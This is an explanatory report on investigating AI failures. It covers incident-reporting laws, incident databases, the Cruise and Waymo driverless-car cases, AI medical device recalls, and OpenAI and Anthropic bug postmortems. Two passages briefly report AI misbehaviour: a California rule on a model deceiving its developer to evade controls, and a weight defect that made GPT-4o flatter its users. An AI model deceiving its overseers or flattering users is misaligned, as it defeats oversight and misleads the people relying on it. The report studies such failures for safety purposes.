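The EU's demand for a root cause analysis is the strongest of these. But the third draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models, which Ezell and colleagues quote, calls for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable", so a provider that keeps few records could meet this requirement with a thin report. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, the EU had not explained how to carry out the analysis or which information to base it on.

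These laws mostly don't cover near misses. California makes an exception when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU's definition of a reportable incident for high-risk systems requires actual harm. Under such a rule, a nuclear regulator would probably have received no report of the 1977 near miss at Davis-Besse. Wider reporting would bring in more such warnings, but also far more reports to read.

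### What public databases can show

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news articles and voluntary submissions, help people find out whether a kind of failure has happened before, in which sectors and with what harm. But they rarely contain the logs or system details needed to establish a cause. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a driverless vehicle that has two accidents, one after braking unexpectedly and the other after misreading a stop sign. A broad classification could record both as collisions with the same technical cause.

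AI incident databases, like adverse event reports on medical devices, can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Even the number of failures is uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs, or that harms people in many separate deployments of one model, is one incident or many. Databases also define incidents differently, and no single classification scheme covers the whole AI Incident Database. A scheme based on the technology of ten years ago would put most of today's incidents under "other".

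Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used this database to study whether organisations monitor their AI systems. They began with 1,365 records, kept 1,123 after a first screening, and based their findings on 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers detected 456 of these (95%), and the organisations' own monitoring detected the other 24. In 77.1% of the incidents, Mumtaz et al. found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires of high-risk systems.

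These figures reflect publicity more than monitoring, because a company that finds and repairs a defect quietly does not appear in the news. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported only 38.3% of incidents and automatic monitors caught the rest. The two studies cover different kinds of incident, but the contrast suggests that a news-based collection can miss a lot. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias and note that a lack of public evidence does not prove a breach. The monitoring rule also did not apply for most of the period they studied.

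They also report that 87.5% of internally detected incidents complied at least partly with the EU's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the others. This comparison is partly circular because they used the way an incident was detected as one sign of whether monitoring existed, so internal detection almost guaranteed a better score.

Better reporting forms would make future collections more useful. Sidhu and colleagues propose a form in which reporters first describe what the system did, without explaining it, and list suspected causes separately. Reporters would also mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and could correct an early guess in a later report linked to the first.

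### Privacy against evidence

The full input is the most useful record and also the most private. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and quarrels, and an agent's log may include their emails and bank pages. In May 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and those that broke its usage rules for up to two years. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it.

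Deleting logs after 30 days protects users but also destroys evidence of failures that are reported late. If the delay between a failure and the complaint about it is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, 37% of complaints will arrive after the provider has deleted the log. Limits on access can also delay an investigation while the data still exist, as Anthropic's restrictions on which staff could read conversations did in 2025.

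Removing names from records only partly protects privacy, because others can sometimes identify people from the remaining details. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a short initial period and extending that period if an investigation becomes necessary. They suggest longer storage where failures are more likely or more serious, for instance when an agent can spend a user's money, and strict conditions for customers who want no storage. Longer storage is difficult to apply because somebody has to recognise these higher-risk settings in advance.

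Providers can reduce the conflict by separating the records. Model versions, settings, software versions and change logs usually contain no personal data, so providers can keep them for years. If a user later supplies a copy of the conversation, investigators can combine it with these records to rebuild much of the incident. This works less well for agents, because users seldom have a copy of everything the agent read.

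### Who should investigate

At present, the developer usually investigates its own system because it holds the logs and understands the software. It also has reasons to keep the findings private and to look for causes that are cheap to fix. It may find causes only within its own organisation, as the owner of Davis-Besse did. But an AI incident can involve a model developer, the company that built a product on the model, and the maker of a tool, none of which can see the others' records.

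The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board. Ezell and colleagues call for governments to build the capacity to investigate causes, with secure reporting channels and powers to make companies keep and share data, but they do not design a body like Shneiderman's. They also want developers to prepare secure access for investigators, who may need to run the original model or examine its internal workings.

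The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, already has some of these powers over certain systems, including those a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the 2026 amendments, it can enter premises, copy records, question staff, appoint outside experts and order a company to retain data. But it enforces the law and can impose fines, whereas air accident investigators usually work separately from the regulator and do not assign blame.

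An independent body would have serious difficulty finding experts. Most people who understand the newest models work for the companies it would investigate, and Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the skills to analyse incidents in depth. If only a few officials may see the logs, the public can't check their conclusions, but publishing the logs in full would expose users' conversations and details that attackers could exploit. Publishing redacted findings and regular reports on trends would help. Companies may also share less if their admissions could be used against them in court.

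There would be too many incidents to investigate them all, since a popular AI service can produce more failures in a day than any board could study in a year. The board would have to choose which to investigate, perhaps deaths, serious near misses and failures that recur across several companies, and leave the rest to developers. It would also need a law requiring companies to keep records from the start, because an order to retain data cannot recover logs that a company has already deleted.

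## Investigating driverless vehicles and AI medical devices

Driverless cars come closest to keeping the records that most AI investigations lack. They store a moment-by-moment record of what their cameras and laser scanners (*lidar*) detected and what their software decided. Two US agencies with long experience of vehicle accidents can use these records. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls. The NTSB investigates road as well as air accidents and makes recommendations.

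### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit her. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and published Exponent's report, partly redacted, in a filing to California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

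Exponent put the recorded events on one clock, which starts when the Cruise car touched the pedestrian:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The car's software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
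| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one wheel is turning differently from the others and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Exponent treated the impact and the later movement as separate failures. It concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the impact even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with the pedestrian, but its own figures suggest that the car had time to. Braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the impact, and the Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.1 seconds before that braking point. A computer can react well within 2.1 seconds. A human driver probably could not have stopped in time, since Exponent allows two to three seconds for a person to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than a second for braking.

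The later movement came from a rule about what to do after a collision. Depending on the estimated severity, the car either made an emergency stop or pulled over to the outermost lane, out of traffic. The software estimated severity partly from which side of the car had been hit, which it determined from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the lidar units used for tracking could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, so the car pulled over.

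The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the car's map, and the software did not classify the location as suitable for stopping.

| Part of the system | What went wrong | Role according to Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and planning | Did not anticipate that the Nissan might throw the pedestrian into the car's lane | Contributing factor in the impact |
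| Collision detection | Took a frontal impact for a side impact | Root cause of the later movement |
| Object tracking | Lost the pedestrian's true position | Contributed to the wrong impact side |
| Map | Mislabelled the lane's edge | Contributing factor in the later movement |
| Object classification | Recognised the pedestrian only intermittently | None in the later movement |

The last row shows how to rule out a plausible cause, in this case a model's failure to recognise a person. The post-collision rule treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so better recognition alone would not have changed the response.

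The map error also fits the definition of a root cause, since the car would presumably have stayed put if the label had been correct. Exponent's ranking still makes sense, because correcting the map would have helped only in the outermost lane. A car in a middle lane would still have tried to pull over.

Exponent found no hardware failure and no reported software fault. Because the parts worked as built, bench-testing each one would probably have found nothing. Investigators needed the recordings to review the software's perceptions, predictions and plans frame by frame. The recordings showed that the software had briefly detected the pedestrian's legs under the car without tracking them, and that the car finally stopped because of the wheel speeds. This work relied on the models' outputs and did not require tests of their internals.

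### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled 950 copies of its software on 7 November 2023, and the affected versions went back two years, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*. The update changed how the car responds to a collision, particularly with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of it. Cruise stated that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October, according to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025).

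Cruise never tested that claim in driverless service, because it had stopped its driverless operations and later went out of business. A longer period of service might not have been enough to test it either. In a recall statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise estimated that a similar collision could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/*λ* rule, Cruise would have needed 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all.

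NHTSA could look beyond the one accident because it had the power to demand data. Cruise supplied 2,759 reports on how its cars behaved near pedestrians or after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision with one. A regulator that received only injury reports would have seen three of the 2,759.

Recordings are less useful if the company does not pass on what they show. In a second investigation, Cruise's lawyers at Quinn Emanuel reviewed the company's dealings with regulators and found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. Staff tried to play the full video at these meetings but were hampered by poor internet connections, and they did not describe the dragging. NHTSA received the video within hours, yet Cruise's first two written reports to the agency left out the dragging.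 The lawyers found no intent to deceive. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of withholding information about the dragging.

Neither investigation examined how Cruise's organisation had shaped the design. Exponent did not review Cruise's safety culture or its overall safety systems, and Quinn Emanuel left safety processes to engineers. As a result, nobody publicly explained why the designers allowed a car to move off without first locating the person it had hit, or why Cruise's tests had not included that case. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer working only from the two published reports, examined the collision for design lessons. One concerns the *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a state in which a car can safely wait after something goes wrong. A car usually reduces risk by pulling out of traffic,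 but not when somebody is under it.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. Outsiders found many others. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a bus while children were getting off. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA reasoned from this mileage and its discussions with the company that earlier incidents were likely. In Austin, Texas, cameras on the buses recorded the violations, and by 20 November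 the city's school district, Austin ISD, had counted 19 since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week.

Waymo traced the failure to a combination of two features. Its software had long tried to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new method, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would move off. Testing either feature alone might not have revealed the problem.

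The company had installed a fix on every affected car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case, and filed the recall on 10 December. The filing covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 related traffic citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

The recall report does not specify whether Waymo retrained a model or added a rule to the code around it. This matters for judging the fix, because engineers can read a rule but have to test a retrained model.

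### Did the fix work?

Some violations came so soon after the fix that they are weak evidence of whether it worked. Austin ISD complained that five of its 19 cases had occurred after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reported a software update. But the update was only starting to reach the cars on that date, and some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received it.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's count of violations had risen to 23 by late January 2026. Allowing for holidays, roughly six and a half weeks of school had passed since the count of 19. At the old rate, about ten more violations would have been expected in that time, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would have been about 3%. The fix therefore probably reduced the rate, which supports Waymo's claim of "material improvement", quoted in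 CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, but it clearly did not end the violations.

At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports preliminary findings that a Waymo car in Austin stopped on 12 January for a bus that was loading students. The car asked a human remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The prediction method blamed in the recall does not explain this case, and correcting it could not have prevented the wrong answer. Investigators still have to establish why the car needed to consult the assistant, why the assistant was wrong and why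 one mistaken answer was enough to set the car moving.

There may be further causes. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in early December, Waymo brought two cars to an Austin car park to test them with seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests it wanted to check how well its software recognised the signals. In Atlanta, schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of these came before the August release, that release cannot have caused them.

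On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This is a serious finding because the remedy was supposed to end the problem, but it does not show that the rate of incidents stayed the same. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query opened nearly a year after that. If 20 incidents had occurred in the first period and 25 in the second, most would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.5. Outsiders cannot calculate the real rates because NHTSA's public filing marks the total as confidential (Bot Mutiny's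 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026)).

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Several months of school without a citation would be strong evidence of improvement if cameras and police were catching violations as reliably as before. It would not show that the November update caused the improvement, since Waymo has made other changes. By early December 2026, NHTSA had only begun to look for the causes of the later incidents. The NTSB's investigation, opened in January, was expected to take 12 to 14 months.

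In November 2025, Austin ISD had asked Waymo for a simpler interim measure, keeping its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. Waymo refused. A pause would have worked whether the cause was the prediction method, the remote assistant or something unknown, but it would also have taken the service away from passengers at busy times. Waymo argued that its cars were already safer around school buses than human drivers.

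### Replaying recorded drives

An operator can test a change before release by *replay in simulation*. Engineers feed the sensor data from a recorded drive into the new software and compare its decisions with the old version's. They can repeat one encounter thousands of times without putting anyone at risk, or run it through past releases to find the one in which the failure first appears.

Replay is most convincing when the error occurs before the new software's behavior departs from the recording. In the Cruise collision, the recording remains valid up to the moment the car began to pull over, so engineers can check directly whether an updated version would keep the car stationary. NHTSA's summary gives no details of how Cruise tested its claim.

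Once the new software acts differently from the old, the recording no longer shows what the car would see. If an updated Waymo car waits where the old one drove off, the recorded images show the street from places the updated car never reaches. A simulator then has to generate the missing views and model how other road users behave. A parked bus is fairly easy to simulate, but an impatient driver behind the car or a child who changes direction is harder.

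The choice of recordings matters as much as the simulator. Waymo's remedy stops the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over waiting for a school bus. If a change like this is too broad, cars might also stay put in front of a fire engine. Engineers therefore need to replay encounters in which moving away was correct, as well as the known failures. They also need to keep some failures out of the training data, because a model can learn to handle particular recorded scenes without improving on new ones.

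Even if new software passes every replay, a large fleet could still make errors regularly. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Suppose the number is 5,000, and the new software handles 10,000 varied encounters in simulation without an error. By the 3/*n* rule, its error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 1.5 violations a week, which is the rate that Austin alone had complained about. A replay that covers only the car's software also doesn't test the remote assistant.

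A fleet operator therefore needs several kinds of evidence. Replay can show that the known failure mechanism is gone. Releasing the new version gradually lets the operator compare it with the old one on the same streets in the same weeks, though it is hard to justify keeping a version known to be dangerous. After that, the operator has to count violations per school bus encounter and examine each new violation for a different cause.

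### Recalls of AI medical devices

Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the US market after the FDA clears them as substantially equivalent to older products, often without a clinical trial. The ASR XL hip implant reached the market by the same route.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, followed by delayed or lost function. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, meaning no published evidence that they worked on real patients' data.

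The early timing of the recalls suggests that some defects could have been found before sale. But many of the devices were new when the study ended, so their later recalls had not happened yet, which inflates the share of early recalls. The link between recalls and missing validation is also only an association. Defects have more chances to surface in widely used products, and large manufacturers may be better at detecting and reporting them. A recall of an AI-enabled device may also have nothing to do with the AI, since a scanner could be recalled for a loose cable.

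### Why adverse event reports rarely identify a model's error

Adverse event reports don't always show whether a device's AI made a wrong prediction or something else failed, such as a loose cable. In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024), Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. They judged that 108 of them, about 25%, might involve the AI. Another 148, or 34%, contained too little information to tell.

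Failures of AI medical devices are hard to investigate partly because the harm is often an omission. If a program for reading mammograms fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist also misses it, there is no visible malfunction. The patient may be diagnosed a year later at another hospital, where nobody knows that a program was used. Even a doctor who suspects that a program was involved may not know which version was running or what it displayed.

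A single error does not show that a model is defective. Suppose a manufacturer states that its program finds 90% of cancers. The program will then miss 10 in every 100 on average, even when it works as promised. If it finds only 80% at one hospital, perhaps because the scanner there is different, it will miss about 20, but the extra 10 will look just like the expected 10, so the hospital can detect the problem only from the miss rate. Twenty misses among 100 cancers would be convincing evidence, since a program that really finds 90% would miss that many only about once in 500 times. But if 5 in 1,000 women screened have cancer, the hospital has to screen about 20,000 women to collect 100 cases, and then has to find out about the cancers that everyone missed.

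A diagnostic model's equivalent of a hip implant registry would record every output, the model version that produced it and the patient's eventual diagnosis.

### A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a company that sells software for electronic patient records, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. Andrew Wong and colleagues, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

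The Michigan team measured how often Epic's model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the team found 63%. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the hospital stays, and at a commonly used alert level the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%. It also raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

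Epic objected that the study did not account for the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. That may explain part of the gap, and so may differences over when a patient counts as having sepsis. Lowering the alert threshold could have caught more cases, with more false alarms, but it could not have raised the 63%, which doesn't depend on the threshold. In 2022, Epic released a revised version and recommended training it on each hospital's own patient data.

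Adverse event reports probably would not have revealed this weakness, because doctors had no reason to think about the model when they received no alert and could ignore false alarms. The evaluation revealed it because the hospital knew the outcomes of patients both with and without alerts.

Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers consider how a model's performance may change in use and explain in their applications for authorisation how they plan to monitor it. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comments on how to measure performance in practice, including how to detect changes in patients, equipment or clinical habits. Comparing recent inputs with the training data is quick and can give an early warning. But a change in inputs does not always make a model worse, and performance can also fall for other reasons, so measuring it still requires collecting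 diagnoses.

### Recalls without parts lists, and failures without specifications

One advantage of software recalls is that they can be completed quickly. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days because it owned every car and knew which version each was running, while Boeing 777 operators needed many months to replace a heat exchanger. A formal recall also gives the regulator a remedy on record that it can review later, as NHTSA did in November 2026 when it questioned one that had been in place for almost a year.

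Recall law treats a product as a set of identifiable parts. NHTSA's standard recall report form has fields for a part number, a supplier and the cause. In Waymo's report on its software, the part number is "N/A" and the fields for the supplier's name and the cause are blank, although Waymo explains the cause elsewhere on the form. The recalled "component" is all software released from 20 August until just before 5 November. A manufacturer with a bad batch of brake hoses can replace only the hoses, but a retrained model may behave differently in situations unrelated to the defect, so its manufacturer has to test the whole model again.

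A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer describe future changes to a model, and the tests each new version must pass, when it first applies for FDA authorisation. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The manufacturer therefore commits to a pass mark before seeing the results, but only for changes it anticipated.

Investigators also need to know what the system should have done. They can look this up for a flight computer, and traffic law covers what a car should do around a stopped school bus. Cruise's engineers had no rule specifying exactly what a car should do with a person out of sight beneath it, so Exponent used a human benchmark. It wrote that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

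Waymo has used human drivers as a benchmark differently, by comparing rates. Its safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on a recall, and the company points out that human drivers in Austin used to do so more than 10,000 times a year. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would commit about 54 in a 36-week school year, or roughly 0.5% of the human total. They would be better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.5% of the traffic meeting the buses, and Waymo's statement does not include that share. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman rejects this kind of defence, arguing that a good overall safety record does not excuse a known danger to children that the company has repeatedly failed to fix.

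## Finding defects in the software around an AI model

When a defect in the software around a chatbot's model spoils an answer, the server may log nothing unusual, because it still returned text on time. Most monitors count crashes, delays and error messages, so they can miss such a failure until users complain.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's AI cloud services with those in its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. Monitors on the AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%). Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service, so the gap may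 have narrowed since.

In 14.5% of the severe AI incidents, the service returned bad output without reporting an error. Across all the severe incidents, the main causes were infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%) and bugs in code (21.5%). Customers' mistakes and operators' errors made up the rest. The study has no category for defects in the trained model, so it can't show how often the model was the cause. It did find that an ordinary defect, such as a faulty graphics chip, can turn answers into gibberish and so look like a defect in the model.

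### Holding the model fixed

To separate the two, engineers keep the weights the same and change one layer of the software around them.

| Engineers compare | They keep the same | A difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Two types of chip | Weights, input, settings | The hardware or the code written for it |
| Two versions of the app | Weights, user's request | A change between the versions |
| The full product and direct access to the model | Weights, user's request | The product's instructions, memory or settings |
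| Two versions of the weights | All surrounding software | The trained model |

A defect in the weights, such as the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, should appear on every machine that runs them, while a defect in one group of servers should affect only the users whose requests go there. Answers vary by chance, so one good answer from one setup and one bad answer from another prove little. Engineers can instead score hundreds of answers from each setup, or compare something that doesn't vary by chance, such as the exact input that reaches the model.

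OpenAI used most of these comparisons in October 2025, after complaints that its coding agent Codex had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team first simplified the system by removing more than 60 *feature flags* (switches that turn a piece of code on or off) and moving all employees to the setup that customers used. A new feedback form let engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer.

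The team then tested each type of hardware, a long series of app versions and two months of changes to the instructions. Some older machines did slightly worse, so the team removed them. It also compared the raw input across several months and found two extra line breaks, which did not affect performance. A bug in the code that constrains the model's output had made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

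The team acknowledged that none of this explained a general decline. A change in use was probably part of the cause. More sessions had become so long that the software replaced the conversation with a summary, and tests confirmed that results got worse with each summary.

### Three bugs at once

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own service or through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. In early August 2025 some users began to complain about worse answers, but the company could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes what it found:

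| Bug | Began | First fix | Models | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | Sonnet 4 | All three, at very different rates |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | 4 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own |

The first bug sent short requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle very long documents. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August in how the company spread work between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the next one would probably go there too. Some people therefore got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

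About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Even a small error rate can affect that many users. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

The second bug was a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting.

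Overlapping bugs make it hard to judge a fix. Anthropic ended the corrupted output on 2 September, but the other two bugs were still producing bad answers. Anyone judging that fix by the number of complaints could have concluded that it had failed. The company's diagnosis also changed over time. In the status log *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported two resolved issues on 9 September, added Opus 3 to the second issue on 12 September, and linked to the account of three bugs on 17 September.

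### The bug behind the workaround

Before software randomly picks a model's next word, it discards unlikely candidates. A *compiler*, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a particular chip, can speed up this work by changing how precisely the chip stores some of the numbers.

Rounding can cause errors when two steps use different precision. For example, one step might find that the most likely word has a probability of 0.4012, and the next might keep only words at least that likely. If the second step has the same word's probability rounded to 0.4004, it discards the word. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most likely word when the temperature was zero, the setting at which it should always choose that word, and they added a workaround.

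In August 2025 they traced this to the precision mismatch, rewrote the code and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a second defect. To save time, the software used a shortcut that finds the most likely words without sorting the whole list exactly. The shortcut may make small mistakes among the least likely words, which hardly matter, but a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results.

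This happened only with certain model configurations and certain *batch sizes*, the number of requests a chip processes together. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had debugging tools on. The engineers eventually wrote a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors, which ruled out the weights and the users' requests as the cause.

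Engineers confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code there on 4 September. They withdrew it from Opus 3 only on 12 September, after noticing complaints that fitted the same bug. An immediate extent-of-condition check on every model that used the code might have avoided the eight-day delay. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code there too. They also replaced the shortcut with an exact method that is slightly slower.

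A workaround can therefore protect against defects that the engineers who wrote it didn't know about. Before removing one, engineers can run the new code with and without it on every type of chip. If the results differ, the workaround still affects them.

### How many clean trials are enough?

By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out a defect that shows in 0.8% of requests takes

3/0.008 = 375

trials without a failure, for 95% confidence. In the worst hour, fewer than 20 would have been enough. On Bedrock, where misrouting peaked at 0.18%, it would have taken about 1,700, and on Vertex AI, where the rate was below 0.0004%, more than 750,000.

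These figures hold only if the trials are independent. With sticky routing, all the requests in one conversation may go to the same server, so a tester needs 375 separate conversations. The tester also has to recognise a failure. If only one misrouted answer in ten is visibly worse, the number of conversations rises to 3,750.

Average test scores are even less sensitive. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Suppose Sonnet 4 solves 80% of coding tasks on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the average falls by only 0.16 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, engineers would need to run about a million tasks each before and after the change. If they tested the two types of server separately, about 80 tasks on each would be enough.

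### Three product changes in spring 2026

In early March 2026 Anthropic began to look into new complaints about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April |
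| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April |

Developers with direct access to the same models did not have these problems, so the weights were not the cause. The first change was a deliberate trade-off, not a bug. High effort sometimes made the program appear frozen, and the company's tests showed only slightly worse results at medium effort. Users could switch back, but most kept the default.

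The second change contained a real defect. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation for the model to use at the next step. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once after an hour's break, to make resuming the session cheaper, but it cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. As the agent lost more of the record of why it had made its earlier choices, it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug probably also made users reach their usage limits faster, because the system could no longer reuse stored input.

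The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and trial use by staff. After the complaints, engineers still needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Two unrelated experiments made the cause harder to find. One tested message queues and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tried the public version.

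Trials in fresh sessions would not have revealed this bug, however many were run, just as flights in new aircraft would not have revealed Aloha Airlines' fatigue cracks. Idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, were normal for the developer Simon Willison (2026). He had 11 open at the time and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automatic reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which changes to check. Judging the reviewer would also require knowing how many false alarms it raises on harmless changes.

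In September 2025 Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of the systems its customers use. Seven months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. The defects were new, but the first round of corrective action had not fixed the weakness in detection. Anthropic then promised to have more staff use the exact public version, as OpenAI had already arranged for Codex, and to release some changes gradually.

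### Removing instructions one at a time

The third change was an instruction for the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the standing instructions to measure the effect of each, a method called *ablation*. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

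A drop this small is easy to miss. If the share of tasks solved fell from 80% to 77%, engineers would need to run nearly 3,000 tasks with the line and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Chance can also produce an apparent drop. About one in 20 harmless lines will seem to matter at the usual 95% standard. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed the same drop, though Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks. Removing the line had little downside, so the company did not need stronger proof.

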